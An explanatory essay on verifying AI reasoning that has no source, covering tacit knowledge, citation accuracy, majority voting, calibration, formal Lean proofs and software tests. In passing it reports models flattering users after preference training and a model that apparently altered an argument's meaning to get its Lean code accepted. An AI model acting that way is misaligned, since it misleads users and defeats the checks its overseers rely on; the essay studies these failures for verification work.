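# How humans can verify AI reasoning that has no external source to check against, and what the checking costs

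## What does it mean to check reasoning that has no source?

Verifying an AI system's output means finding independent grounds for accepting or rejecting it. When a language model, an AI trained on large amounts of text to produce text, cites a court ruling or a drug trial, a reader can open the document and see whether it supports the claim. A source in this sense is any document, dataset or record outside the AI in which people can look the claim up. Much of what people ask language models for has no source. A model may conclude that two facts together rule out a plan, or recommend one plan over another, when no document contains the conclusion or the recommendation. Computer scientists have only recently asked whether people can check such output and how much work that takes. Philosophers and economists much earlier studied the related question of how much human expertise is ever written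 down.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, introduce the problem with a software company whose engineers work with an AI coding assistant. Suppose that Alice, a senior engineer there, asks the assistant how her team's programs should connect to their database. The answer contains three statements:

- (a) According to its documentation, the library that manages the connections allows each program ten of them by default.
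- (b) The team runs six copies of its program, so at busy times the database may face sixty connections, and it accepts only fifty.
- (c) The team would do better to put one shared connection service in front of the database than to adjust the limit in every program.

Alice can look up (a). She can't look up (b), because nobody has written about her six copies and her database, but she can re-derive it with one multiplication and one comparison. She can neither look up (c) nor settle it with a calculation. The recommendation depends on how often her colleagues change their programs, how they would cope if a shared service failed at night, and how much weight each of these deserves. An experienced engineer who gave the same advice might struggle to explain all the reasons for it.

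### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A statement like (c) may lack a source because nobody thought the knowledge behind it was worth writing down, or because nobody is able to write it down. The difference is important for verification, but researchers have often not distinguished the two cases clearly.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, was interested in people's inability to explain what they know. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) opens with his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may even hold a wrong theory of it. She relies on many small muscular adjustments while attending to the ride as a whole, and she would ride badly if she turned her full attention to the adjustments. Polanyi found the same structure in intellectual work.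 Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a medical student learns to recognise the disease at the bedside, and goes on improving for years. Doctors can teach diagnosis, but their instructions always leave a gap that the student has to close by her own effort. Polanyi did allow that an outside observer can recover part of what the performer cannot tell, as motion studies do for physical skills.

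The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka applied the distinction to companies. *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (Nonaka, 1994) defines explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can transmit in formal, systematic language, and tacit knowledge as personal and hard to formalise or communicate. Nonaka called the conversion of tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge externalisation, and described groups doing it through dialogue, metaphor and analogy. "Hard to formalise" is a weaker condition than Polanyi's "cannot tell", and it suggests that people could convert tacit knowledge with enough effort.

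In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge rests on social judgement. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins writes that the relational kind is tacit "for no deep reason": someone is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise that a newcomer needs to be told. Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee". The kinds usually occur together. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, for instance, but deciding how far an acceptable loaf may depart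 from the ideal remains a collective judgement. Alice's (c), which appeals to what suits a team, looks like a similar mixture.

All of this feels the same to a learner, which is one reason people confuse it. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Nobody succeeded from written instructions alone. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, one obstacle was that a certain electrical lead had to be short. Scientists who copied a working machine built in a short lead without knowing that it mattered. Anyone who knew this could have written it down. The essay doubts whether this was knowledge at all, since nobody involved knew anything about the lead and they succeeded by copying.

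Economists made the point about effort most strongly. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, wanted to limit the use of "tacit knowledge", which they thought had become a catch-all term. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* summarises their three categories: what people have articulated, what they could articulate but have not, and what they cannot articulate. Whether anyone writes down the second kind depends on the perceived costs and benefits. Cowan, David and Foray also describe groups whose members know their written rules so well that nobody consults the document any more, so outsiders can easily mistake the rules for tacit knowledge. Some of what Alice takes for pure judgement may have a forgotten written source.

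This literature provides three terms. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has written down and that others can cite. Implicit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down, whether or not anybody could. Tacit knowledge is the part of implicit knowledge that its holder cannot fully put into words. Liu and colleagues define implicit knowledge as what people have not extracted because the work exceeds the perceived benefit, and they cite Polanyi for this definition. It really comes from Cowan and colleagues; Polanyi's cyclist could not fully explain how she rides even if she made the effort. If effort alone keeps people from writing down the grounds for (c), then an easier way of doing so would give Alice something to examine. If the grounds are tacit, an easier method will recover only part of them. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) have tried to measure how large each share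 is in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*.

### How a language model acquires unwritten habits

Training gradually adjusts a language model's numerical parameters so that it predicts the next piece of text more accurately. Facts help with prediction, and so do regularities in how people work. A large collection of code contains manuals, but it also records millions of small decisions about when to split a function or check an input. Most of the rules behind these decisions are not written down, but a model can still come to follow them.

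*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers that two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, gave to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. A document's influence is an estimate of how the probability of an answer would change if the document had carried more or less weight in training. The answers to the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions tended instead to show a procedure, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line, and the same documents also influenced answers to other questions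 of the same type with different numbers.

The tasks were simple and the models small by present standards, so the percentages will not apply to Alice's assistant. But the pattern is relevant to her problem, because even someone with the whole training collection might find no document that states the model's conclusion, only documents in which people worked in a similar way.

Some of those people made mistakes that models can repeat. In *Model See, Model Do*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 one-line errors from Java projects, each paired with the programmers' later correction, and checked which versions appeared in a public code collection used to train several small open models. When the models completed the surrounding code, they produced the faulty line far more often than the corrected one. This tendency was considerably stronger when the faulty line was in the training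 data, and only slightly weaker when the correction was. The problem extends beyond single lines. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on code models, counts ten papers that connect insecure training examples with security weaknesses in generated code.

Models acquire good reasoning habits in the same way. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports work on four: checking results, backing out of a failed approach, setting sub-goals, and reasoning backwards from the goal. Models that already show these habits improve with further training that rewards success, while models without them struggle to benefit from it.

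Liu and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that a model absorbs expert reasoning and systematic error alike and cannot distinguish them. In the Java study, two measures based on the probabilities the models gave to each piece of a line favoured the corrected version, whatever the training data had contained. The models therefore contained some information about which line was right, but it often didn't show in what they wrote. Alice still cannot tell from (c) alone whether it reflects the practice of good engineers or a fashion that they gave up ten years ago.

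### Four ways to verify a claim

Verification is any procedure that gives independent grounds for accepting or rejecting a claim or a step of reasoning. Alice can look up a claim in a source. She can re-derive it from premises she already accepts, by hand or with a program. She can wait for the outcome and compare it with what the assistant led her to expect. Or she can rely on an endorsement, which is a named, competent person's recorded judgement that the claim holds within a stated scope.

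| | (a) What the documentation contains | (b) What follows for Alice's system | (c) Which design suits her team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look it up | Settles the matter | Confirms the premises only | At best finds similar cases |
| Re-derive it | Nothing to derive | Settles the step, given the premises | Reaches some supporting arguments |
| Wait for the outcome | Shows whether the library behaves as documented | A load test takes an afternoon | Takes months, with no comparison |
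| Rely on an endorsement | Possible but seldom needed | Possible but seldom needed | Often the only grounds before building |

Alice can settle (a) completely by looking it up, because (a) is a statement about the documentation. The look-up doesn't prove that the library really stops at ten connections. For that, she has to trust the people who wrote the page, which is close to relying on an endorsement. Re-derivation also has a limit, because any error in the premises carries through to the conclusion. If the real default is twenty, her multiplication is still correct but the conclusion about sixty connections is wrong. However, she can check the arithmetic without knowing how the assistant arrived at (b).

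Outcomes are a limited guide to (c). The team will build one of the two designs and never learn how the other would have turned out. If the shared service runs well for a year, that may be because the design was right or because the engineers were good enough to make either design work. By then the company has also paid to build and run it. The remaining check is endorsement, for which Alice might ask a colleague who has run both kinds of system. The colleague's approval gives her independent grounds only if the colleague weighed the question and did not simply find the assistant's answer convincing. Even then, the approval is only as reliable as the colleague's judgement in similar cases.

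### The claim that only explicit knowledge can be verified

The central claim of Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning is that AI models learn from explicit and implicit knowledge, but "only explicit knowledge can be verified". A person can compare a citation with its source, but a habit of reasoning stored in a model's parameters has no source or documented reasoning to inspect. They argue that present methods do not help, because none gives a person a piece of reasoning to examine and approve. These methods fetch documents for the model to use, compare its answers with one another, have a second model grade them, adjust its parameters, or store its past interactions. The abilities that make AI most useful, which they list as reasoning, judgement and intuition, therefore go unchecked. They propose a structured record, called a Knowledge Object,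 of a claim, its evidence, its limits and the people who have validated it.

They also say that 5–20% of knowledge is documented and the rest is implicit. That figure comes from an estimate about organisations, and they apply it to AI training data without measuring it separately, so it supports little more than their expectation that the unwritten part is large.

The thesis has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker is that present tools can verify only explicit knowledge, and only against sources, according to the paper's abstract. The stronger is that nobody can verify knowledge that has no source. The weaker could be true and the stronger false, and statement (b) already counts against the stronger, because Alice verifies it without any source that contains it. Liu and colleagues could answer that the reasoning for (b) becomes explicit once the assistant prints its working. But "explicit"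 would then mean only that the steps are visible, and anything a model can print would qualify. They reject that definition themselves, because printed reasoning can be plausible and still misreport how the model reached its answer.

Their remedy also assumes that people can verify implicit knowledge once someone has written it down, so the fairest reading of the thesis is that people can't verify reasoning while it is unwritten. On that reading, (b) is the easy case, and the dispute is about (c): how much of the judgement can be written down, and whether Alice could tell good judgement from bad once she read it.

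## What do today's reliability methods check, and what do they miss?

The reliability methods that Liu and colleagues criticise each compare a model's answer with something different, and this determines which errors they can catch. Alice's three statements make good test cases: (a) the documented default of ten connections, (b) the conclusion that sixty connections would exceed the limit of fifty, and (c) the recommendation of a shared service.

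### Retrieval with citations

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the web or a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that cites them. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), searching raised models' accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points.

The method suits (a) best, because Alice can open the cited page and see whether it gives ten as the default. She has to open it, because a working link to a relevant page is little evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, then fetched the cited pages. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. But the pages supported the claims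 only 39 to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which allowed more searching, lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many pages.

These levels may be too pessimistic. An AI judge graded the claims and marked any it was uncertain about as unsupported. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the cited page may not have been meant to support. Results from other evaluations vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one benchmark with citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, and another in which the best system reached 65% for citation quality.

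Bad citations often accompany bad answers. In one part of *Retrieved but Not Read*, 27 of 33 citations in outdated answers failed to support the claim, compared with only 6 of 694 in current answers. A reader who opened the cited pages would have had reason to doubt most of the outdated answers. The models based many answers on the short extracts that a search engine displays, not on full pages.

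Journalists have found similar problems in AI assistants' answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four popular assistants. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 31% had serious sourcing problems.

The best-known figures come from law. Liu and colleagues write that specialised legal tools err in 17 to 34% of queries, but the original range, in *Hallucination-Free* (2025), is 17 to 33%. It describes LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products from when GPT-4 was the natural comparison. Later evidence is mixed. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a test of legal research in which AI tools equalled or exceeded lawyers' accuracy. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research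 on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not consistently decline. It also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, though growing use of AI would raise that count even if the models improved. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the legal studies measure different tasks and that each is a snapshot of particular tools. The studies therefore can't establish a trend, and no later figure directly updates the 17 to 33% range.

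Software can do some of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors but scored only 55% on a measure that also penalises false alarms. If both figures come from the same count, about six in ten of its alarms were false. All the models struggled with subtle errors.

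An argument can be unsound even when its citations are real and support the sentences that cite them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority has to justify the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of proceedings. The barristers' chambers No5 similarly argue that an answer may cite only real cases and still miss the decisive distinction between them.

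Human authors make citation mistakes too. Liu and colleagues write that models' 99% confidence intervals contain the truth only 65% of the time, and they cite *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023). The survey is real and on the right topic, but it contains no experiments and first appeared about two years before the measurement was published in *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025).

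Retrieval can help Alice with the premises of (b). The default of ten is in the documentation, and the six copies and the limit of fifty may be in files that the assistant can read. But finding several linked facts is harder than finding one. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models questions about a large folder of invented financial documents. The models were right 92 to 100% of the time when a question needed two linked look-ups, and 38 to 71% when it needed five. Only seven questions needed five, and a later audit found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the software graded answers.

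Even when all the premises are available, retrieval doesn't check the comparison of sixty with fifty. For (c), a search would find articles by engineers who like shared connection services. Those articles would be evidence that some engineers recommend this design, but not that it suits Alice's team.

### Taking the commonest answer

Self-consistency needs no documents. The developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it generates text, and keeps the most common answer. The idea is that right answers will agree with each other more often than wrong ones do.

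Majority voting makes the answer a model already gives most often more likely to be the final one, so whether it improves accuracy depends on the question. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 70% of the time. The majority of nine independent attempts is then right about 90% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 10% of the time.

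Voting can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Suppose instead that Alice's team has installed a new version of the library, which allows twenty connections by default, while nearly all the code in the model's training data used the old default of ten. She asks the model nine times how many connections her six copies can open. Eight answers multiply six by ten and give 60, and one adds the two numbers and gives 16. The vote removes the 16 and returns 60, with 89% agreement, but the right answer is 120. Nine hundred attempts would not help. The votes would look the same if the default were ten and 60 were correct, so Alice can't tell from them which default applies, but she can find it in the documentation.

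Such cases are common on hard questions, at least for small models. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers per question from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the expected accuracy, compared with a single answer, on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly because voting helped a lot on a few questions. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. Where the answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for the better model and 28.6% for the other.

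Larger models make fewer errors overall, but *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated in every sample stay as frequent or become more so as models grow. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing their parameters, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, and for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems the rate rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting remained about as useful overall, although the remaining errors were harder for it to remove.

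Asking different models doesn't solve the problem, because they often share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some coincidence is inevitable in a multiple-choice test, but here it was enough to make a majority vote of fifteen models less accurate (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

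For Alice, then, voting is most useful for catching occasional slips in the arithmetic of (b). For (a), it shows only that the model keeps producing the same number. For (c), it shows which design the model recommends most often, which could easily be one that has gone out of fashion.

### Confidence and calibration

Developers can also estimate how likely an answer is to be right by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probabilities it assigned to its words, or training a classifier on its internal state. Geng and colleagues distinguish two properties that a confidence score may have. It may rank answers well, so that right ones tend to score higher than wrong ones. It may also be well calibrated, which means that it matches how often answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence would be right.

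Epstein and colleagues tested the calibration of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and other small models on order-of-magnitude questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. For each question, the models gave a range that should have a 99% chance of containing the true answer. On average, 65% of the ranges contained it. The researchers then corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. They measured how far the true answers fell outside the models' ranges on questions with known answers, and widened all later ranges by enough to have covered 99% of those answers. This brought coverage on new questions close to 99%. The method requires known answers to similar questions, but no insight into the model.

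Newer models vary too much to summarize in a single figure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), while five models scored worse than the guesser would.

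Models that sound equally confident can differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading test by Sánchez, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84% of the time.

Models can also be overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It chose 87 and gave itself a 62% chance on average, but settled only nine (10%). Its forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, since it settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a chance of 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). These were forecasts of success, not judgements of finished answers, but they show that scores can be far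 too high and still help someone decide which problems to look at first.

Part of the problem may lie in how models report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but that it is almost unrelated to the internal pattern behind the confidence they state. The researchers made stated confidence more accurate by adjusting it to follow the signal. The Java study of one-line errors found a similar gap between models' probabilities and their output.

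In practice, confidence scores are used to decide who should answer a question. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system in which a small model answers first. If its confidence is too low, a larger model tries, and if the uncertainty is too high, the question goes to a human expert. The researchers calibrate the scores on 100 questions with known answers and assume that every response is either correct or incorrect.

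Alice's company could realistically meet both conditions for (a) and (b) by collecting a hundred questions about documentation and capacity and grading the answers. It couldn't realistically meet either condition for (c), because no set of graded recommendations exists for teams like hers, and advice can be good in some respects and bad in others. If the assistant stated 90% confidence in the shared service, Alice would have no record to judge that number against.

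### Training on preferences, and agent memory

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what people prefer. Direct preference optimisation does this without a separate model to predict the preferences. Both methods check answers against human judgement, so they look promising for (c).

But the raters compared other answers, during training, and knew nothing about Alice's team. They may also have preferred some answers because they were clear or agreeable. Liu and colleagues note that models still tell users what they want to hear after such training. If Alice has already hinted that she likes the idea of a shared service, the recommendation may partly reflect her hint. She also cannot find out which ratings shaped (c), or whether a past correction covers her case. Influence estimates like those of Ruis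 and colleagues can partially trace answers to training documents, but they don't show that anyone approved the answer. Preference training can make (a), (b) and (c) more likely to be right, but it gives Alice no grounds for accepting a particular one.

Agent memory stores material from earlier sessions so that the model can retrieve it later. Some systems keep past conversations, and others keep lessons that the model wrote after succeeding or failing at a task. This works much like retrieval, except that the documents come from the model's own history.

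That history may contain errors. Suppose the assistant once recorded the library's default as ten, and the team has since upgraded to a version with a default of twenty. The system will retrieve the old note whenever someone asks about connections, and each new answer based on it may produce another note. The same can happen with (c) if a colleague once said in passing that shared services are usually better. Liu and colleagues say that present systems do not distinguish validated entries from guesses. They accept that developers could add a field for this, but expect that people would skip an optional field in a system designed mainly to help the model find things.

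### The quality formula and the missing methods

Liu and colleagues sort all these methods with a formula that they adapt from research on information quality:

output quality = model capability × context quality × context relevance

The context is the knowledge the model receives along with the question. Its quality includes its accuracy, its structure and whether anyone has validated it, and its relevance is how well it fits the task. In this scheme, retrieval improves relevance and, through citations, part of context quality. Memory adds relevant context. Training, voting and confidence estimates concern only the model's capability. Liu and colleagues want Knowledge Objects to supply the missing part of context quality, a record of human validation.

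The formula is a way of classifying methods, which Liu and colleagues call a diagnostic framework. They give no units or estimates for its three factors, so it cannot predict how much a validated record would improve an answer. The multiplication is also hard to take literally, because a model without supplied knowledge would have an output quality of zero, yet models answer many questions well from their parameters alone. And the formula includes validation as part of quality, although (c) could be excellent advice that nobody has checked. If a colleague endorsed the advice, Alice would know more about it, but the advice itself would be the same.

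The argument about the methods is mostly right. They can confirm the premises of (b) or find an error in it, but none of them gives Alice independent grounds for accepting (c). Liu and colleagues overstate one point when they write that methods based on the model's internal states have no external ground truth. A confidence score has an external ground truth if developers have corrected it against known answers, though that ground truth applies to a class of questions and not to the reasoning behind any single answer.

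The larger weakness is that the list omits proofs, tests and track records, which people also use to verify reasoning. Because these other methods exist, the failure of the listed ones doesn't show that "only explicit knowledge can be verified". For example, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine conjectures that nobody had settled before, so there was no source to check the solutions against. Khaitan and colleagues checked them with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof.

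## When can reasoning be checked without a source?

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics that people or AI models have written in its formal language. It confirmed GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's nine geometry results. Proofs checked this way are the clearest example of reasoning that people can verify without looking up the answer. Software tests check programs in a similar way, though less conclusively. A record of past results can also give people reason to trust a judgement that nobody can explain.

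### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof reduces every step to the axioms of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that this takes so many steps that people leave the checking to a computer.

Lean treats a proof as an object that has to match its statement. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When someone applies this function to a proof of A, a small program called the kernel checks that the input really is a proof of A and that the output is a proof of B. It checks every step this way, including the steps of any earlier theorem the proof uses, down to the axioms.

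To confirm Alice's statement (b), that her six copies may open too many connections, Lean's kernel multiplies six by ten and compares 60 with the limit of 50. If the limit were 70, no permitted steps would lead to that conclusion, and Lean would reject the proof however convincing the explanation beside it. Lean can't check the premises, so Alice still has to look them up.

The most striking case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read a line every second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct.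 (Mathlib is Lean's main library, with nearly 300,000 theorems.)

The communities had checked four things. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the vetted statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run code, so a malicious author could not have interfered with them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains instructions for repeating the work. The fastest checker needs a large computer but takes less than four minutes.

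On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed all his checks the next day, as the long version had. He is also preparing a guide for human readers, but the 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true while they were still working out why.

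Nobody verified the proof by comparing it with a source or by reading and approving the 17 million lines. Liu and colleagues' account of verification does not allow for this case.

Proof checkers can have faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traced the mistake to a missing check in its kernel. An outdated version of an independent checker had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura and his team fixed the kernel within an hour of the report.

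Lean now comes with four additional checkers, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche is not fully independent of it, and a bug in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still cause an error. Its developers therefore made a second version in another programming language. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

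The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof himself. This fairly describes someone who reads only the announcement, but readers who doubt the announcement can run the checkers themselves, whatever they think of Alpöge or Claude. Running the checkers won't help them understand the proof, which is a separate benefit and the one Friedman seems to miss most.

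### What a formal proof leaves for people to check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, points out. A sign error is easy for a reader to miss, but Lean's kernel would have rejected any step that depended on it. The withdrawals don't show how many errors remain in the other manuscripts without code, because readers had only a day to look.

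Lean code alone does not show that a paper's main theorem has been checked, either. Xena counted 290 results with code and found that in about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its code is a corollary that is weaker than the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

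Even when the code seems to state the right theorem, someone has to read it closely. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem. Accidentally making a statement too easy, for example by adding a condition that no number satisfies, is more dangerous because Lean would then accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem.

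Some statements take much more work to check than others. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, using definitions that experts had examined before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how those definitions were added to the library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones, and it describes the success of Axiom's proof as the best evidence that they are correct.

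Lean checks only the version of an argument written in its own language. A model often writes the argument in ordinary language first and then translates it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that the model can change the meaning of a step to get the code accepted. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The formal proof can still be valid, but a reader who learns the argument from the ordinary-language version is relying on a text that nobody has verified.

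Lean can confirm that all the checked theorems in OpenAI's release are valid, but it can't determine which of them are worth a mathematician's time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) distinguishes the validity of a scientific claim from its novelty and significance, which are partly social judgements.

Until recently, this kind of verification took more work than most people could do. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The amount of human work is therefore much less of an obstacle in mathematics than it was. In most other fields the obstacle is that people reason from observations and loosely defined concepts, and Ma accepts that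 no formal proof is available there.

### Software tests

Most programs have no proof of correctness, so programmers test them by running them on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Such a test doesn't need a source that contains the solution, and it works no matter how the author arrived at the code. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that AI researchers call code and mathematics "verifiable domains" because proofs are either correct or not, and code either runs or doesn't.

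However, code can run and still be wrong. Suppose the assistant writes Alice's team a function that reports how many more connections the database can accept. It computes 50 minus the number of connections requested. Alice tries it with 10, 30 and 50 requests and gets 40, 20 and 0, which are all correct. With 60 requests, which her team may reach at busy times, it returns −10 when the right answer is 0.

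More tests make such an error less likely to go undetected, but they rarely rule it out. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests. If the program passes all 300, Alice can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%, provided the tests resemble real use. But if it handles a million requests a day, it could still fail on thousands of them.

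A proof can sometimes close this gap. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a file-compression library, into the Lean programming language. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved that it was correct for every possible input. But "correct" means that the program meets a specification, and people have to choose one that captures what they want. For example, they might require that unpacking a packed file always restores the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would also meet that requirement.

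Some companies combine proofs with tests, as Amazon does for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of the software, then run the model and the real software on the same inputs to look for differences. The proofs cover every input to the model, but only tests check that the software customers use matches the model.

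Unlike proofs, tests can expose a false premise. If the library allows twenty connections by default, a formal proof of (b) that starts from ten will still be valid, but a load test on a copy of Alice's system would show up to 120 connections. She could also test parts of (c) by simulating a busy day with each design. This would show how the designs perform under load, but not how her colleagues would cope if the shared service failed at three in the morning.

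### Track records

Proofs and tests need something in writing, such as a theorem or a program, but a track record can be checked without it. Polanyi's cyclist cannot explain how she keeps her balance, but anyone can judge how well she does it by counting her falls.

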